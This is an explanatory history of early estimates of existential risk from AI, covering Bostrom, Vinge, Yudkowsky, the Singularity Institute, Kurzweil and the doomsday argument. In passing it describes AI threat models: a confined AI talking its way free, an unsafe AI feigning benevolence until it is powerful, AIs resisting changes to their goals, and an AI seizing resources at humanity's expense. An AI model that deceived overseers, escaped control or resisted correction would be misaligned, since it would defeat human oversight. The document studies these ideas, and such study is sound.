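# Early estimates of existential risk from AI, 2000 to 2015

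## Who made the early estimates and what they were estimating

Between about 2000 and 2015, before deep learning came to dominate AI, a small number of philosophers, scientists, conference organisers and bloggers gave numerical estimates of the chance that AI, or any disaster, would destroy humanity. Some gave their personal judgement. Others derived a number from a theoretical argument, polled a conference audience, sent questions to AI researchers or surveyed the readers of a website. Their estimates differ widely, partly because they disagreed about what machines will do and partly because they were answering different questions.

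### Extinction, existential risk and global catastrophe

The usual definition of "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction risk is narrower, covering only the risk that no humans survive. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) lists extinction as one of four classes of existential catastrophe. In the other three, humanity survives but stagnates forever below the highest level of technology it could achieve, reaches that level in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches it in good shape but later permanently ruins its prospects.

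A person's estimate of existential risk should therefore normally be higher than their estimate of extinction risk. AI can be an exception, because Bostrom used "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever its biology. Bostrom (2013) explained in *Existential Risks FAQ* that if humans evolved into another species, or replaced themselves with intelligent machines, that would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. It would depend on how good the new beings' lives were. Someone who expects machines to be worthy successors could consistently think that *Homo sapiens* is likely to disappear and that an existential catastrophe is unlikely.

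The threshold for a global catastrophe is lower and vaguer than the one for an existential risk. On a web page about its 2008 book on the subject, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute said that an earthquake that killed 10,000 people would not qualify and an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million would, but it gave no exact cut-off between the two. Other writers set the threshold as high as a billion deaths. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan could kill tens of millions and so count as a global catastrophe, but Bostrom did not list it as an existential risk because it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential.

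A larger war is harder to classify. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, since only extinction ends a history that might run for another billion years. At the population of 2013, the 99% war would leave about 70 million people alive, which is a global catastrophe by anyone's threshold but not extinction. Whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on whether the survivors ever rebuild, and people who agree about the war itself can disagree about that.

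Philosophers still disagree about exactly how to define existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves discusses whether the definition should be based on lost potential or on lost expected value (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up). Few survey respondents in this period probably had such a fine distinction in mind.

### The intelligence explosion

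Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks a human can. Superintelligence means an intellect far better than the best human minds in almost every field. Most of the worry about AI in these years was about the step from AGI to superintelligence and how quickly it might happen.

The idea of an "intelligence explosion" goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than its makers could, the better machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote that the first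 ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He was hopeful on balance, and began the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also thought it more probable than not that one would be built in the twentieth century.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's argument and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the future stop working. He then went through the obvious remedies:

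- **Confinement.** A mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would, given enough of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free.
- **Built-in rules.** Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than unrestricted ones, so competition would favour the dangerous models.
- **A ban.** Every advance in automation carries such an advantage that a country which forbade it would only make sure that someone else got it first.

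Vinge called the physical extinction of the human race "one possibility", and perhaps not the scariest, but gave no probability for it. If his argument is right, the arrival of superintelligence would be hard to prevent and hard to control, but the argument doesn't establish what goals the machine would have.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, concentrated on that last point. He used "Friendly AI" for a powerful AI whose goals are good for humanity and "unfriendly AI" for one whose goals are not. An unfriendly AI need not be hostile. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found, thought the danger was an AI indifferent to humans, and dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction. Such an AI might take the scarce resources humans need to live and use them for some other purpose. In Bostrom's example from 2002, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem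 turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked the question. People who expected smarter-than-human intelligence and worked to bring it about safely called themselves singularitarians.

### A very small field

The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry names Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky as the founders of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which began in 2000. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, because it had agreed with Singularity University, a separate organisation, to avoid confusion between their names (MIRI, 2013). Singularity University had acquired the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in December 2012.

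Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. The group blog Overcoming Bias started in November 2006, with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers. LessWrong, a community site about rationality, grew out of the blog and opened in 2009. Its readers became unusually willing to put probabilities on their beliefs. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was founded at Cambridge in 2012, and the physicist Max Tegmark and others set up the Future of Life Institute in the United States in 2014.

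This list makes the field look larger than it was. In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides its director, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by Anders Sandberg (2024), who was one of the three. The institute was then mainly concerned with the ethics of human enhancement rather than extinction, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, and one of its main projects was an EU-funded study of cognitive enhancement. Sandberg recalls that researchers sometimes worked on less relevant topics just to pay the bills. Four people took part in MIRI's first research workshop in November 2012, and only one of them, Yudkowsky, worked for MIRI. MIRI (2013) lists two of the others at Google and one at Berkeley.

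The same people were also involved in each other's institutions. Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky had all been on one mailing list for futurists in the 1990s. Bostrom advised the Singularity Institute, Hanson was a research associate at FHI, Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on catastrophic risks, and FHI's administrator became the first executive director of the Cambridge centre. Three similar estimates from this circle are therefore weaker evidence than three similar estimates from strangers, because its members may have influenced each other's views.

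### AI as it stood

Forecasters had little to measure in the AI of the time. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and over the next decade programs were developed that could filter spam, rank web pages and transcribe speech passably, but each did only the job it was designed for. Only a minority of AI researchers pursued general intelligence, and they had their own small conference series, which met in Oxford in December 2012.

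Believers in an intelligence explosion saw more in this record than most researchers did. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* begins its case with a 1956 program that could prove mathematical theorems and the observation that computers surpass human abilities in new ways every year. But nobody had a good way to estimate a date from such achievements. Vinge had relied largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The Singularity Institute suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would need new insights, which don't follow a trend that forecasters can extend.

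The deep learning period began with a result in the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs had five guesses to name the object in each photograph, choosing from a thousand categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a large neural network that had learned from more than a million labelled images. It missed about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the next best team. Most of the estimates from 2000 to 2015 either predate the contest or come from people who could not yet know how much would follow from it.

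The year 2015 is a reasonable place to stop because the people working on the subject had changed to some extent by then. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), which was a bestseller. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico and gave out its first research grants. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million of that money, by Sandberg's account, while FHI's founding funder had given £1.3 million over the whole of 2006 to 2012. FHI members also began to publish regularly at AI conferences, partly to answer practitioners who doubted that AI safety had any real science in it. Later estimates come from a larger and better-funded field, and were made when deep learning was already prominent.

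### How to read a figure

The probability of some disasters can be estimated from how often they have happened. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom estimated that a body at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every half a million years, or roughly a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. The chance of extinction is smaller still, since he thought that would probably take a body 3 to 10 kilometres across. There is no comparable record for superintelligence, so a probability for it is a degree of belief, someone's best estimate from the available evidence. Such an estimate can be reasonable even if the danger turns out never to have existed. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a genuine risk at the time because the people who had to decide whether to go ahead did not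 know that.

Since nobody can check such a number against a record, its meaning depends heavily on how it came about. Four questions help with any figure from the period:

1. Which outcome does it cover?
2. By when?
3. Conditional on what?
4. Who answered?

In 2013, Bostrom reported that people who had looked into the subject typically put total existential risk through the end of the century at 10–20%. The estimate is unconditional and covers existential catastrophe from every cause, with no separate share for AI. It includes catastrophes that humans survive. Few people had examined the issue, and most of them had taken it up because it worried them. This created a selection effect, because a physicist who thought the subject silly would have given no estimate rather than a low one such as 0.01%. Bostrom warned that such estimates lean heavily on subjective judgement and that the most reasonable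 figure might be substantially higher or lower.

The time horizon can change an estimate more than readers tend to expect. If the risk were a constant 10% per century, the chance of getting through ten centuries would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The risk over the next thousand years would therefore be about 65%.

The conditions attached to an estimate have an even larger effect. Suppose a researcher, Anna, believes there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives by 2100, a 4% chance that it arrives by 2040, and a 50% chance that it wipes out humanity almost at once if it arrives. Her probability of extinction from AI by a given date is the chance that AGI has arrived by then, multiplied by the chance of extinction if it arrives.

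| Question | Calculation | Anna's answer |
|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives, will it cause human extinction? | none needed | 50% |
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 0.20 × 0.50 | 10% |
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2040? | 0.04 × 0.50 | 2% |

A journalist who printed only Anna's first answer would make her sound very pessimistic, and one who printed only her last would make her sound fairly relaxed, though both answers reflect the same beliefs. People with different beliefs can also give the same answer. Suppose Ben thinks AGI is 90% likely by 2100 and that, if it arrives, the chance of extinction is about 11%. His answer for 2100 is also 10%. Anna and Ben would seem to agree in a survey that asked only for that number, even though she thinks AGI is unlikely but very dangerous and he thinks it is nearly certain and probably survivable.

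## What the first singularitarian writers said about the odds

The first people to campaign for smarter-than-human AI wrote at length about what it might do but rarely said how likely they thought a disaster was. Yudkowsky came closest, in two remarks on a mailing list in March 1999. He was nineteen, expected nanotechnology to destroy the world, and wanted AI built quickly because he saw it as the way to prevent that. Over the next ten years he came to regard AI itself as a grave danger, but also to distrust the kind of numerical estimate he had given.

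### The race with nanotechnology

Yudkowsky found the subject through Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message of September 1998, he recalled reading one sentence in a library copy of a Vinge book, about history reaching a point where extrapolation breaks down, and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months after reading it, he published an essay, "Staring into the Singularity", which he announced in November 1996 on the Extropians list, the futurists' forum where Bostrom and Hanson also wrote. By Yudkowsky's own summary (1996), the essay explained why beings smarter than humans would be incomprehensible and why it was futile to discuss life after the Singularity. It also offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The announcement gave no odds. Its call for speed fits poorly with its claim that such beings would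 be incomprehensible, since nobody can promise that a mind they can't comprehend will be kind. A list member, Twirlip of Greymist (1996), attacked the claim of incomprehensibility within days, calling the belief in such minds nothing more than religious faith.

By January 1999 Yudkowsky had a more specific reason to hurry. He told the list that the first uses of nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, would be entirely destructive (Yudkowsky 1999). One danger was "grey goo", runaway machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything. He thought deliberate weapons would be even harder to stop. A country could develop them with less visible warning than nuclear weapons, they would be better for a first strike, and an attacker would have more to gain. Deterrence would therefore fail, and a nuclear power that felt threatened might attack before its rival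 was ready. He concluded that "the world will blow up", again without giving a probability, and that humanity's main hope was to get AI first.

In March 1999, in a thread called "Yudkowsky's AI (again)", Yudkowsky estimated that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". Another member of the list, den Otter (1999), quoted the passage in a reply. Yudkowsky's most realistic date for a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and redesigns itself past human level, was 2020. His most optimistic date for his own AI project was 2006. He expected nanotechnological war before 2015, possibly as early as 2003.

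A day later Billy Brown (1999) quoted a second estimate, in which Yudkowsky said that how superintelligences ("the Powers") would treat humans was "a fifty-fifty coinflip". He added that, even after allowing for everything that had to happen first, this chance was an order of magnitude better than that of all the other happy outcomes combined.

Together, the two remarks imply a rough division of the risk, though Yudkowsky did not combine them himself. Let *p* be the chance that AI arrives before something else destroys humanity. The chance of a good outcome through AI is then half of *p*. Other good outcomes add about a tenth as much, or 0.05*p*, so the total chance of survival is 0.55*p*. Setting that equal to 30% makes *p* about 55%.

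| Outcome | Implied chance |
|---|---|
| AI arrives first and treats humans well | 27% |
| AI arrives first and treats humans badly | 27% |
| Humanity survives some other way | 3% |
| Something else, chiefly nanotechnology, destroys humanity first | 43% |

Since 30% was his upper limit for survival, the chance of disaster through AI could be at most 27% on these assumptions. It was probably lower, because he dated the nanotechnological war before AI in both the realistic and the optimistic case. If AI had only a 40% chance of arriving first, the same reasoning would give a 22% chance of survival, a 20% chance of disaster through AI and a 58% chance of any other disaster.

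*Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a tongue-in-cheek post on the EA Forum, credits Yudkowsky with forecasting a 70% or greater chance of extinction from nanotechnology. He didn't make that forecast in his email. The 70% is what remains after subtracting the email's 30% figure from 100%, and it includes some risk from AI.

Yudkowsky (1999) thought that either all humans would survive the Singularity or none would. When den Otter suggested that some people might escape into space, Yudkowsky replied that the chance of some humans being preserved in the Singularity while others died in it was "effectively zero".

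Other members of the list didn't share his pessimism, or drew a different conclusion from it. Brown thought humanity had a very good chance even without an early seed AI. Den Otter (1999) was willing to sacrifice almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could become superintelligent himself. Yudkowsky thought nobody was in a position to be choosy, and said it was by no means certain that AI Powers would be less friendly than Powers that had started out human.

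In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999–2000), Eliezer Yudkowsky set out a plan to develop AI before nanotechnology. He projected that, without intervention, nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world. He first gave nanotechnology even odds of arriving by 2012, then moved the date to 2010 or earlier. He expected AI to take until 2020 at its current rate, so he aimed to finish a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Uploading, the copying of human minds into computers, would take until 2040, and he saw no way to speed it up enough to matter. He defined failure as an event that sterilises the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the solar system. He considered a war with billions of deaths at least a partial failure, but he did not expect a nuclear war to wipe humanity out. He thought it would set civilisation back by ten to fifty years, after which the same race between AI and nanotechnology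 would begin again.

The plan also helps explain why Yudkowsky gave so few numbers. It includes a 30% chance of "nanowar", but only in a worked example of how to compare two courses of action. He argued that a decision should depend on how far an action shifts the probabilities, not on their absolute values. He admitted that he had never done the arithmetic, because getting the relative sizes right to within a factor of ten was enough to tell him what to do. Someone who reasons this way can be certain that AI is urgent without settling whether humanity's chances are 5% or 30%.

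Bostrom made a calmer version of the same argument in 2002. He thought humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that getting it early would shorten the dangerous interval between the first nanotechnological weapons and adequate defences. Getting nanotechnology first, he thought, would do little to make superintelligence safer. His argument does not depend on Yudkowsky's dates, which proved wrong, but the order he recommends is good only if the superintelligence is safe.

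### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky (1999) doubted that an AI's starting goals would matter much in the long run. He wrote that he would do nothing irrevocable without enough superintelligence to reach the same truth whatever ideas he had started with. He allowed that mature Powers might still depend on how they began, but treated this as only one possibility to weigh against others. On this view, the coin flip depended mostly on what the truth turned out to be, and programmers had little influence over it, though people could control the speed.

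When the Singularity Institute opened in 2000, it gave a more confident answer. On its website, it asked whether transhuman minds would be friendly to humanity and answered "Yes" for its own proposed design, adding that the institute would not exist if its members believed otherwise. Because the answer covered only that design, it doesn't contradict the coin flip of the year before. Confidence was also to be expected from people who had just founded an organisation to build such an AI. The institute guessed that its AI would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

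A year later, Yudkowsky treated friendliness as an engineering problem. In the book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he asked whether a new mind's actions would be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile", and set out to design goal systems that would make it benevolent. His analysis of how an AI's psychology would differ from a human's undercut any assumption that kindness comes with intelligence, since kindness might be specific to human minds. He also warned that humanity might not get a second attempt.

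In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a later essay, Yudkowsky asked why his younger self, whom he called "Eliezer2001", had noticed the problem of Friendly AI and carried on. Part of his answer was that people who set out to build AGI were supposed to be ready to start coding, and had no respectable way to announce that they had gone back to working out the basics. He thought that he had absorbed this attitude himself and had not merely feared what others would say. He thought he had probably also flinched from losing his momentum towards a Singularity that seemed "so right and so necessary".

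Yudkowsky's frank account is more informative about the delay than about the odds. He had changed his view of how goals relate to intelligence, without seeing an experiment go wrong or learning that AI was closer than he thought. If enough intelligence leads every mind to the same values, building AI fast is a gamble on those values, but it is reckless if a mind keeps whatever values it starts with and nobody yet knows how to choose them.

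Yudkowsky turned against numerical odds in the same years. In January 2004, on SL4, a mailing list he had set up to discuss the Singularity, he criticized an attempt to put probabilities on a plan for AI. Among other things, he objected to calling a number a "probability" when no theory was strong enough to calculate it, to treating closely related probabilities as independent, and to spreading probability evenly over outcomes just because they can be listed side by side. The first objection would probably also apply to his own 30% figure from 1999. He was most scornful of admitting to a 1% chance of success instead of solving the problem, which he called another excuse for not knowing how to build a Friendly AI.

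Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the danger is "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter he drafted in 2006 for a book on global catastrophic risks that Oxford University Press published in 2008. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes its most famous line, that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The line describes how AI could cause extinction but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

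The draft met resistance on SL4. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed making AI safe by training it on examples and rewards (supervised learning and reinforcement). Yudkowsky answered that the problem he had described applied to those methods in general, and that Hibbard could always appeal to some unspecified algorithm that didn't have it. Hibbard (2006) replied that Yudkowsky had not shown the problem to be general. They disagreed about how much one can conclude from a single example of training gone wrong, and the probability of disaster depends heavily on the answer.

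### The Singularity Institute's paper of 2010

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) declined to predict whether an intelligence explosion would go well or badly. They did not see this as their job, and observed that trying to intervene would be pointless if the outcome were already fixed. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a doctor can give a patient's chances with and without an operation, and both figures help in deciding whether to operate. Anna Salamon, one of the paper's main authors, had multiplied out rough figures of her own in a talk the year before.

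The paper instead makes an argument in three parts. The first concerns the goals an AI would have if nobody took special care. The paper argues that many designs would tend towards maximising some goal. An AI that developed under evolutionary pressure, for example, would favour its own reproduction over supporting humans. An unsafe AI might also imitate a benevolent one until it was powerful, because humans who saw its real goals would destroy it. Good behaviour in early tests would therefore be poor evidence of safety.

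The second part is about resources, which humans need to live and which make almost any goal easier to reach. A superintelligent AI in control of robots could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If another use of that energy served its goals better than keeping people alive, human survival "would become unlikely". This is the closest the paper comes to an estimate, and it depends on two conditions.

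The third part concerns speed, which the writers treated more carefully than their reputation suggests. Each improvement makes an AI better at finding the next one, they wrote, but the easy improvements come first and later ones may be harder. They called the rate difficult to estimate, then gave reasons to expect a high one. If software is the bottleneck, there will already be enough hardware to run many fast copies of an AI once the software works. Humans are also unlikely to be near the upper limit of intelligence, since they are only the first, and "possibly dumbest", species able to build a technological civilisation. An AI with human-like research ability might therefore reach superintelligence before anyone had safety measures in place. Hanson disputed this part in a long public debate with Yudkowsky in 2008.

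The authors made no strong claim about dates. Nobody knew how to build human-level AI, so they could not be very confident that it would arrive within a few decades, but they could not rule it out either. They also argued that a well-designed AI could help cure diseases and avert nuclear war. Because of those benefits and the competitive advantage that Vinge had stressed, they doubted that anyone could enforce a treaty restricting AI.

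### Kurzweil, Moravec and de Garis

Other writers of the time were just as sure that superhuman machines were coming but reached very different conclusions about what would happen to people. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil and the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec both published books on the subject at the end of the 1990s. MSNBC's *When Humans are Obsolete* (1999) reported that three such books had come out at once, prompting a symposium at Indiana University that March subtitled "The End of Humanity?"

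Kurzweil thought humanity had a better than even chance of surviving, and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, reported this estimate to a much larger audience in 2000. The estimate is imprecise, because "better than even" could mean anything from 51% to 99%, and it covered other technologies besides AI. It also allows for a large risk, since even a 60% chance of survival would leave a 40% chance of catastrophe. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil answers "Yeah, basically" when a reader in an imagined conversation asks whether the benefits of AI mean risking the survival of the human race.

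Kurzweil was optimistic because he did not expect AI to be separate from humans. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he conceded that there can be no absolute protection against powerful AI. But he expected it to emerge from many projects and spread through human bodies and brains, so that it would reflect human values because it would be us. He also trusted a free market to select for those values, since customers would have to accept each small step. Neither safeguard would have time to work if one program in one laboratory suddenly improved itself. Kurzweil's optimism and the institute's alarm therefore both depend heavily on how fast AI develops and how widely that development is distributed.

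In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that intelligent machines threaten human existence, and that even machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competing with them. He still recommended building them because, he argued, a deadly virus, an asteroid or an expanding sun will sooner or later end any culture that stays small, while one that grows fast enough has some chance of surviving forever. He thought of the machines as humanity's children and was content for them to carry on the culture in place of biological humans. He could therefore have expected human extinction without expecting an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

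Hugo de Garis, who built artificial neural networks in Japan and later taught in the United States and China, made the most violent forecast of the group. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicted that humanity would split into two camps over whether to build "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than people. "Cosmists" would see building them as a kind of destiny, while "Terrans" would fear extinction and be willing to kill to prevent it. He expected the two camps to fight a war late in the twenty-first century that would kill billions, a global catastrophe but not extinction. In his scenario humans do the killing, and they could do it before any artilect exists. He estimated the scale of the war partly by extending the rising death tolls of past wars. This extrapolation is weak because the two world wars dominate any such trend, and the most destructive war in history had been over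 for sixty years when he wrote.

### Whether high risk follows from the premises

These disagreements show that expecting superhuman machines does not by itself imply a high risk. The Singularity Institute needed further premises, and it argued for some better than others.

If an AI can become far more powerful than humanity before anyone can correct it, pursues its goals without limit, and has goals that leave out human welfare, then extinction follows fairly directly from the argument about resources. Most of the uncertainty is about whether these three conditions hold.

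The third is the most important. Very few of the enormous number of possible goals include keeping people alive, so a goal picked at random would almost certainly be fatal. But engineers don't pick goals at random. Inferring the probability of a bad AI from the number of bad goals requires assuming that their choice resembles a random draw. That assumption is close to spreading probability evenly over the possibilities, which Yudkowsky himself had attacked in 2004.

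The institute's circle responded that builders who try hard will still fail. Sotala, who worked at MIRI, and Yampolskiy give the example of a machine told to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, which might alter people's brains so that they want only what is easy to supply. Human values are complicated and people are often unaware of their own, so a short list of instructions will leave something important out. This is a good reason to think the task is hard, but it does not establish how often serious attempts would fail or how many of the failures would kill everyone.

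Yudkowsky and colleagues argued in 2010 that AIs with most kinds of goals would resist changes to those goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. Mistakes in an AI's original goals would therefore be permanent, but builders who gave it good goals would only have to succeed once.

In this literature, "by default" therefore refers only to what happens if someone builds a self-improving AI and nobody has solved the problem of its goals. A high risk under that condition almost follows from the premises about speed and resources. The institute never estimated how likely the condition was, and its whole purpose was to make it less likely.

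Critics used the term "Scary Idea" for the claim that advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design will almost certainly end badly. In a reply to the LessWrong post *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, one writer suspected that setting out the argument formally would support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency, because the premises were so uncertain that the range of reasonable conclusions would be extremely wide.

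The chance that all three suppositions are true is about 73% if a reader gives each one a 90% chance, conditional on the ones before it, and about 6% if the reader gives each one 40%.

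## Theoretical arguments about how long humanity will last

The singularitarians argued from what a self-improving machine might do, but other writers reached conclusions about extinction without considering any particular technology. Their best-known argument, the doomsday argument, is that the number of people born so far is evidence that humanity will end sooner than one would otherwise expect. Another is based on the fact that astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations. Bostrom called such methods indirect. In about 2009 the Singularity Institute included some of this reasoning in a web tool that worked out what its users' beliefs implied.

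### The doomsday argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument in the early 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie became its main defender. It resembles a guessing game in which a player knows that an urn holds either 10 balls, numbered 1 to 10, or 1,000 balls, numbered 1 to 1,000, and thinks the two equally likely. The player draws a ball at random and gets number 7. The chance of drawing that ball was 1 in 10 if the urn holds 10 balls and 1 in 1,000 if it holds 1,000, so the player should now be about 99% confident that it holds 10.

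Carter and Leslie reasoned in the same way about people. Each person has a birth rank, which is their place in the order of all human births. Writers on the argument often put the rank of someone alive today near 60 billion. Suppose that, after considering war, disease and every other danger, someone gives a 5% chance that 200 billion humans will ever live and a 95% chance that 200 trillion will. They then apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. They multiply each starting probability (prior) by the chance of having their birth rank if that total is correct, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

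| Humans who will ever live | Prior | Chance of any one birth rank | Prior × chance | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 5% | 1 in 200 billion | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 98% |
| 200 trillion | 95% | 1 in 200 trillion | 4.75 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2% |

Because one total is a thousand times the other, any birth rank below 200 billion multiplies the odds on the smaller total by a thousand. The result also depends heavily on the prior. Someone who started with a 0.1% chance of the smaller total would end at 50%, while someone who started at 0.01% would end at only 9%.

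Even the smaller total leaves 140 billion people still to be born, which would take more than a thousand years at about 130 million births a year.

The calculation requires what Bostrom later named the self-sampling assumption. Under this assumption, a person should reason as if they were randomly drawn from everyone in some reference class, in this case all the humans who will ever live. Most of the dispute is about whether people alive today may reason this way even though they weren't actually chosen at random.

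### Gott's version

In 1993, J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, published a version in *Nature* that does not require a prior. He assumed only that the moment at which someone observes a thing is not special. There is then a 95% chance that the moment falls in the middle 95% of the thing's lifetime. At the start of that range, 2.5% of the lifetime has passed, and the future will be 39 times as long as the past. At the end, 97.5% has passed, and the future will be one thirty-ninth as long as the past. *Homo sapiens* had existed for about 200,000 years, so Gott was 95% confident that it would last at least another 5,100 years and at most another 7.8 million.

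Gott's rule uses only how long something has lasted so far and leaves out everything else people know about it. It would give a woman on her hundredth birthday an even chance of reaching 200.

The estimate also depends on whether one counts years or births. By Gott's reasoning, the chance that a species 200,000 years old will end within the next 100 years is 100 divided by 200,100, or about 1 in 2,000. If one counts births instead, 60 billion people have already been born and roughly 13 billion would be born in the next century, so the chance is 13 divided by 73, or about 18%. The second risk is more than 300 times the first, although both calculations use the same principle. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, found a similar spread in published figures, from Gott's chance of less than 2.5% that humanity fails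 to last another 5,100 years to a 2016 estimate of 20% for the next century alone.

### Objections and replies

People new to the doomsday argument often object that a Roman who used it would have been badly wrong. Its defenders accept this, but reply that if everyone who ever lives bets that they are not among the first 5% of humans, 95% of them will win, and the Romans may be among those who lost.

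The choice of reference class is a harder problem. The list of humans might include Neanderthals or genetically altered descendants, or it might include only people who know enough to consider the argument. Each choice changes a person's birth rank and the possible totals. Leslie thought the boundary could be drawn in various places, as long as the meaning of "doom" changed to match. If the list contains only unaltered humans, it could end because people have turned themselves into something else. The argument still works under this reply, but it is less alarming because the list could end without a catastrophe.

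Another objection rests on the self-indication assumption, which holds that a person's own existence is evidence that many observers exist. In the worked example, a world with 200 trillion people has a thousand times as many chances to contain any given person, so it should start with a thousand times more weight. This raises the prior odds against the smaller total from 19:1 to 19,000:1. Updating on a birth rank of 60 billion then lowers the odds to 19:1 again, which returns the probability of the smaller total to its original 5%.

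Bostrom replied with a thought experiment about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories that fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run an experiment to decide between the theories when the philosopher tells them not to bother, because the one with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. His reasoning follows from the self-indication assumption. Most people find it absurd, but some defenders of the assumption accept his conclusion.

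Bostrom did not endorse the doomsday argument either. In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), he held that people should sometimes reason as if they were random samples from a group of observers, called a reference class, because cosmologists need such a principle to test theories of a very large universe. But a person alive today and a person born a million years from now would know very different things, and he saw no reason they must belong to the same reference class. If the class excludes the later people, an early birth rank is no longer surprising. He therefore considered the argument inconclusive, though he did not say it was wrong.

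### Leslie's 30%

In *The End of the World* (1996), Leslie put the chance of human extinction within the next five centuries at about 30%, or about 7% per century at a constant rate. This was a personal judgement that took the doomsday argument into account, rather than a calculation from its formula. He reviewed the known dangers, including nuclear war, disease and pollution, and then argued that the doomsday argument is a reason to take all of them more seriously.

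He also thought the argument was weaker if the future is not yet settled. An urn already contains a definite number of balls, but if chance or free choice will decide how many people are born, there may not yet be a definite total to infer. This probably explains why his figure was not much higher. With the thousandfold shift in the worked example, he would have had to start at about 0.04% to end at 30%, and 0.04% is very low for someone who had just written a book about the many ways the world might end.

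Leslie included computers among the dangers. He considered whether intelligent machines might replace humans, a possibility that Moravec and some others were happy to contemplate. For Leslie, how bad this would be depended largely on whether the machines were conscious. He did not say how much of the 30% he attributed to such machines.

### The Great Filter

The physicist Enrico Fermi is supposed to have asked where all the aliens were. The galaxy contains billions of planets and is old enough for a civilisation to have crossed it many times, yet nobody has seen any trace of one. Hanson's explanation, developed in the late 1990s, was that a "Great Filter" stops nearly all dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads between the stars. To get that far, life has to begin, develop complex cells, become intelligent and survive its own technology, and at least one of these steps must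 be extremely unlikely.

If the unlikely step is in the past, humanity was lucky to get through it. If it lies ahead, almost every civilisation that reaches the present human stage gets no further, and there is little reason to expect humans to be an exception. Bostrom therefore wrote in 2008 that he hoped explorers would find no life on Mars. If life had begun independently on two planets in one solar system, it would probably start easily, and the chance that the unlikely step lies ahead would be higher.

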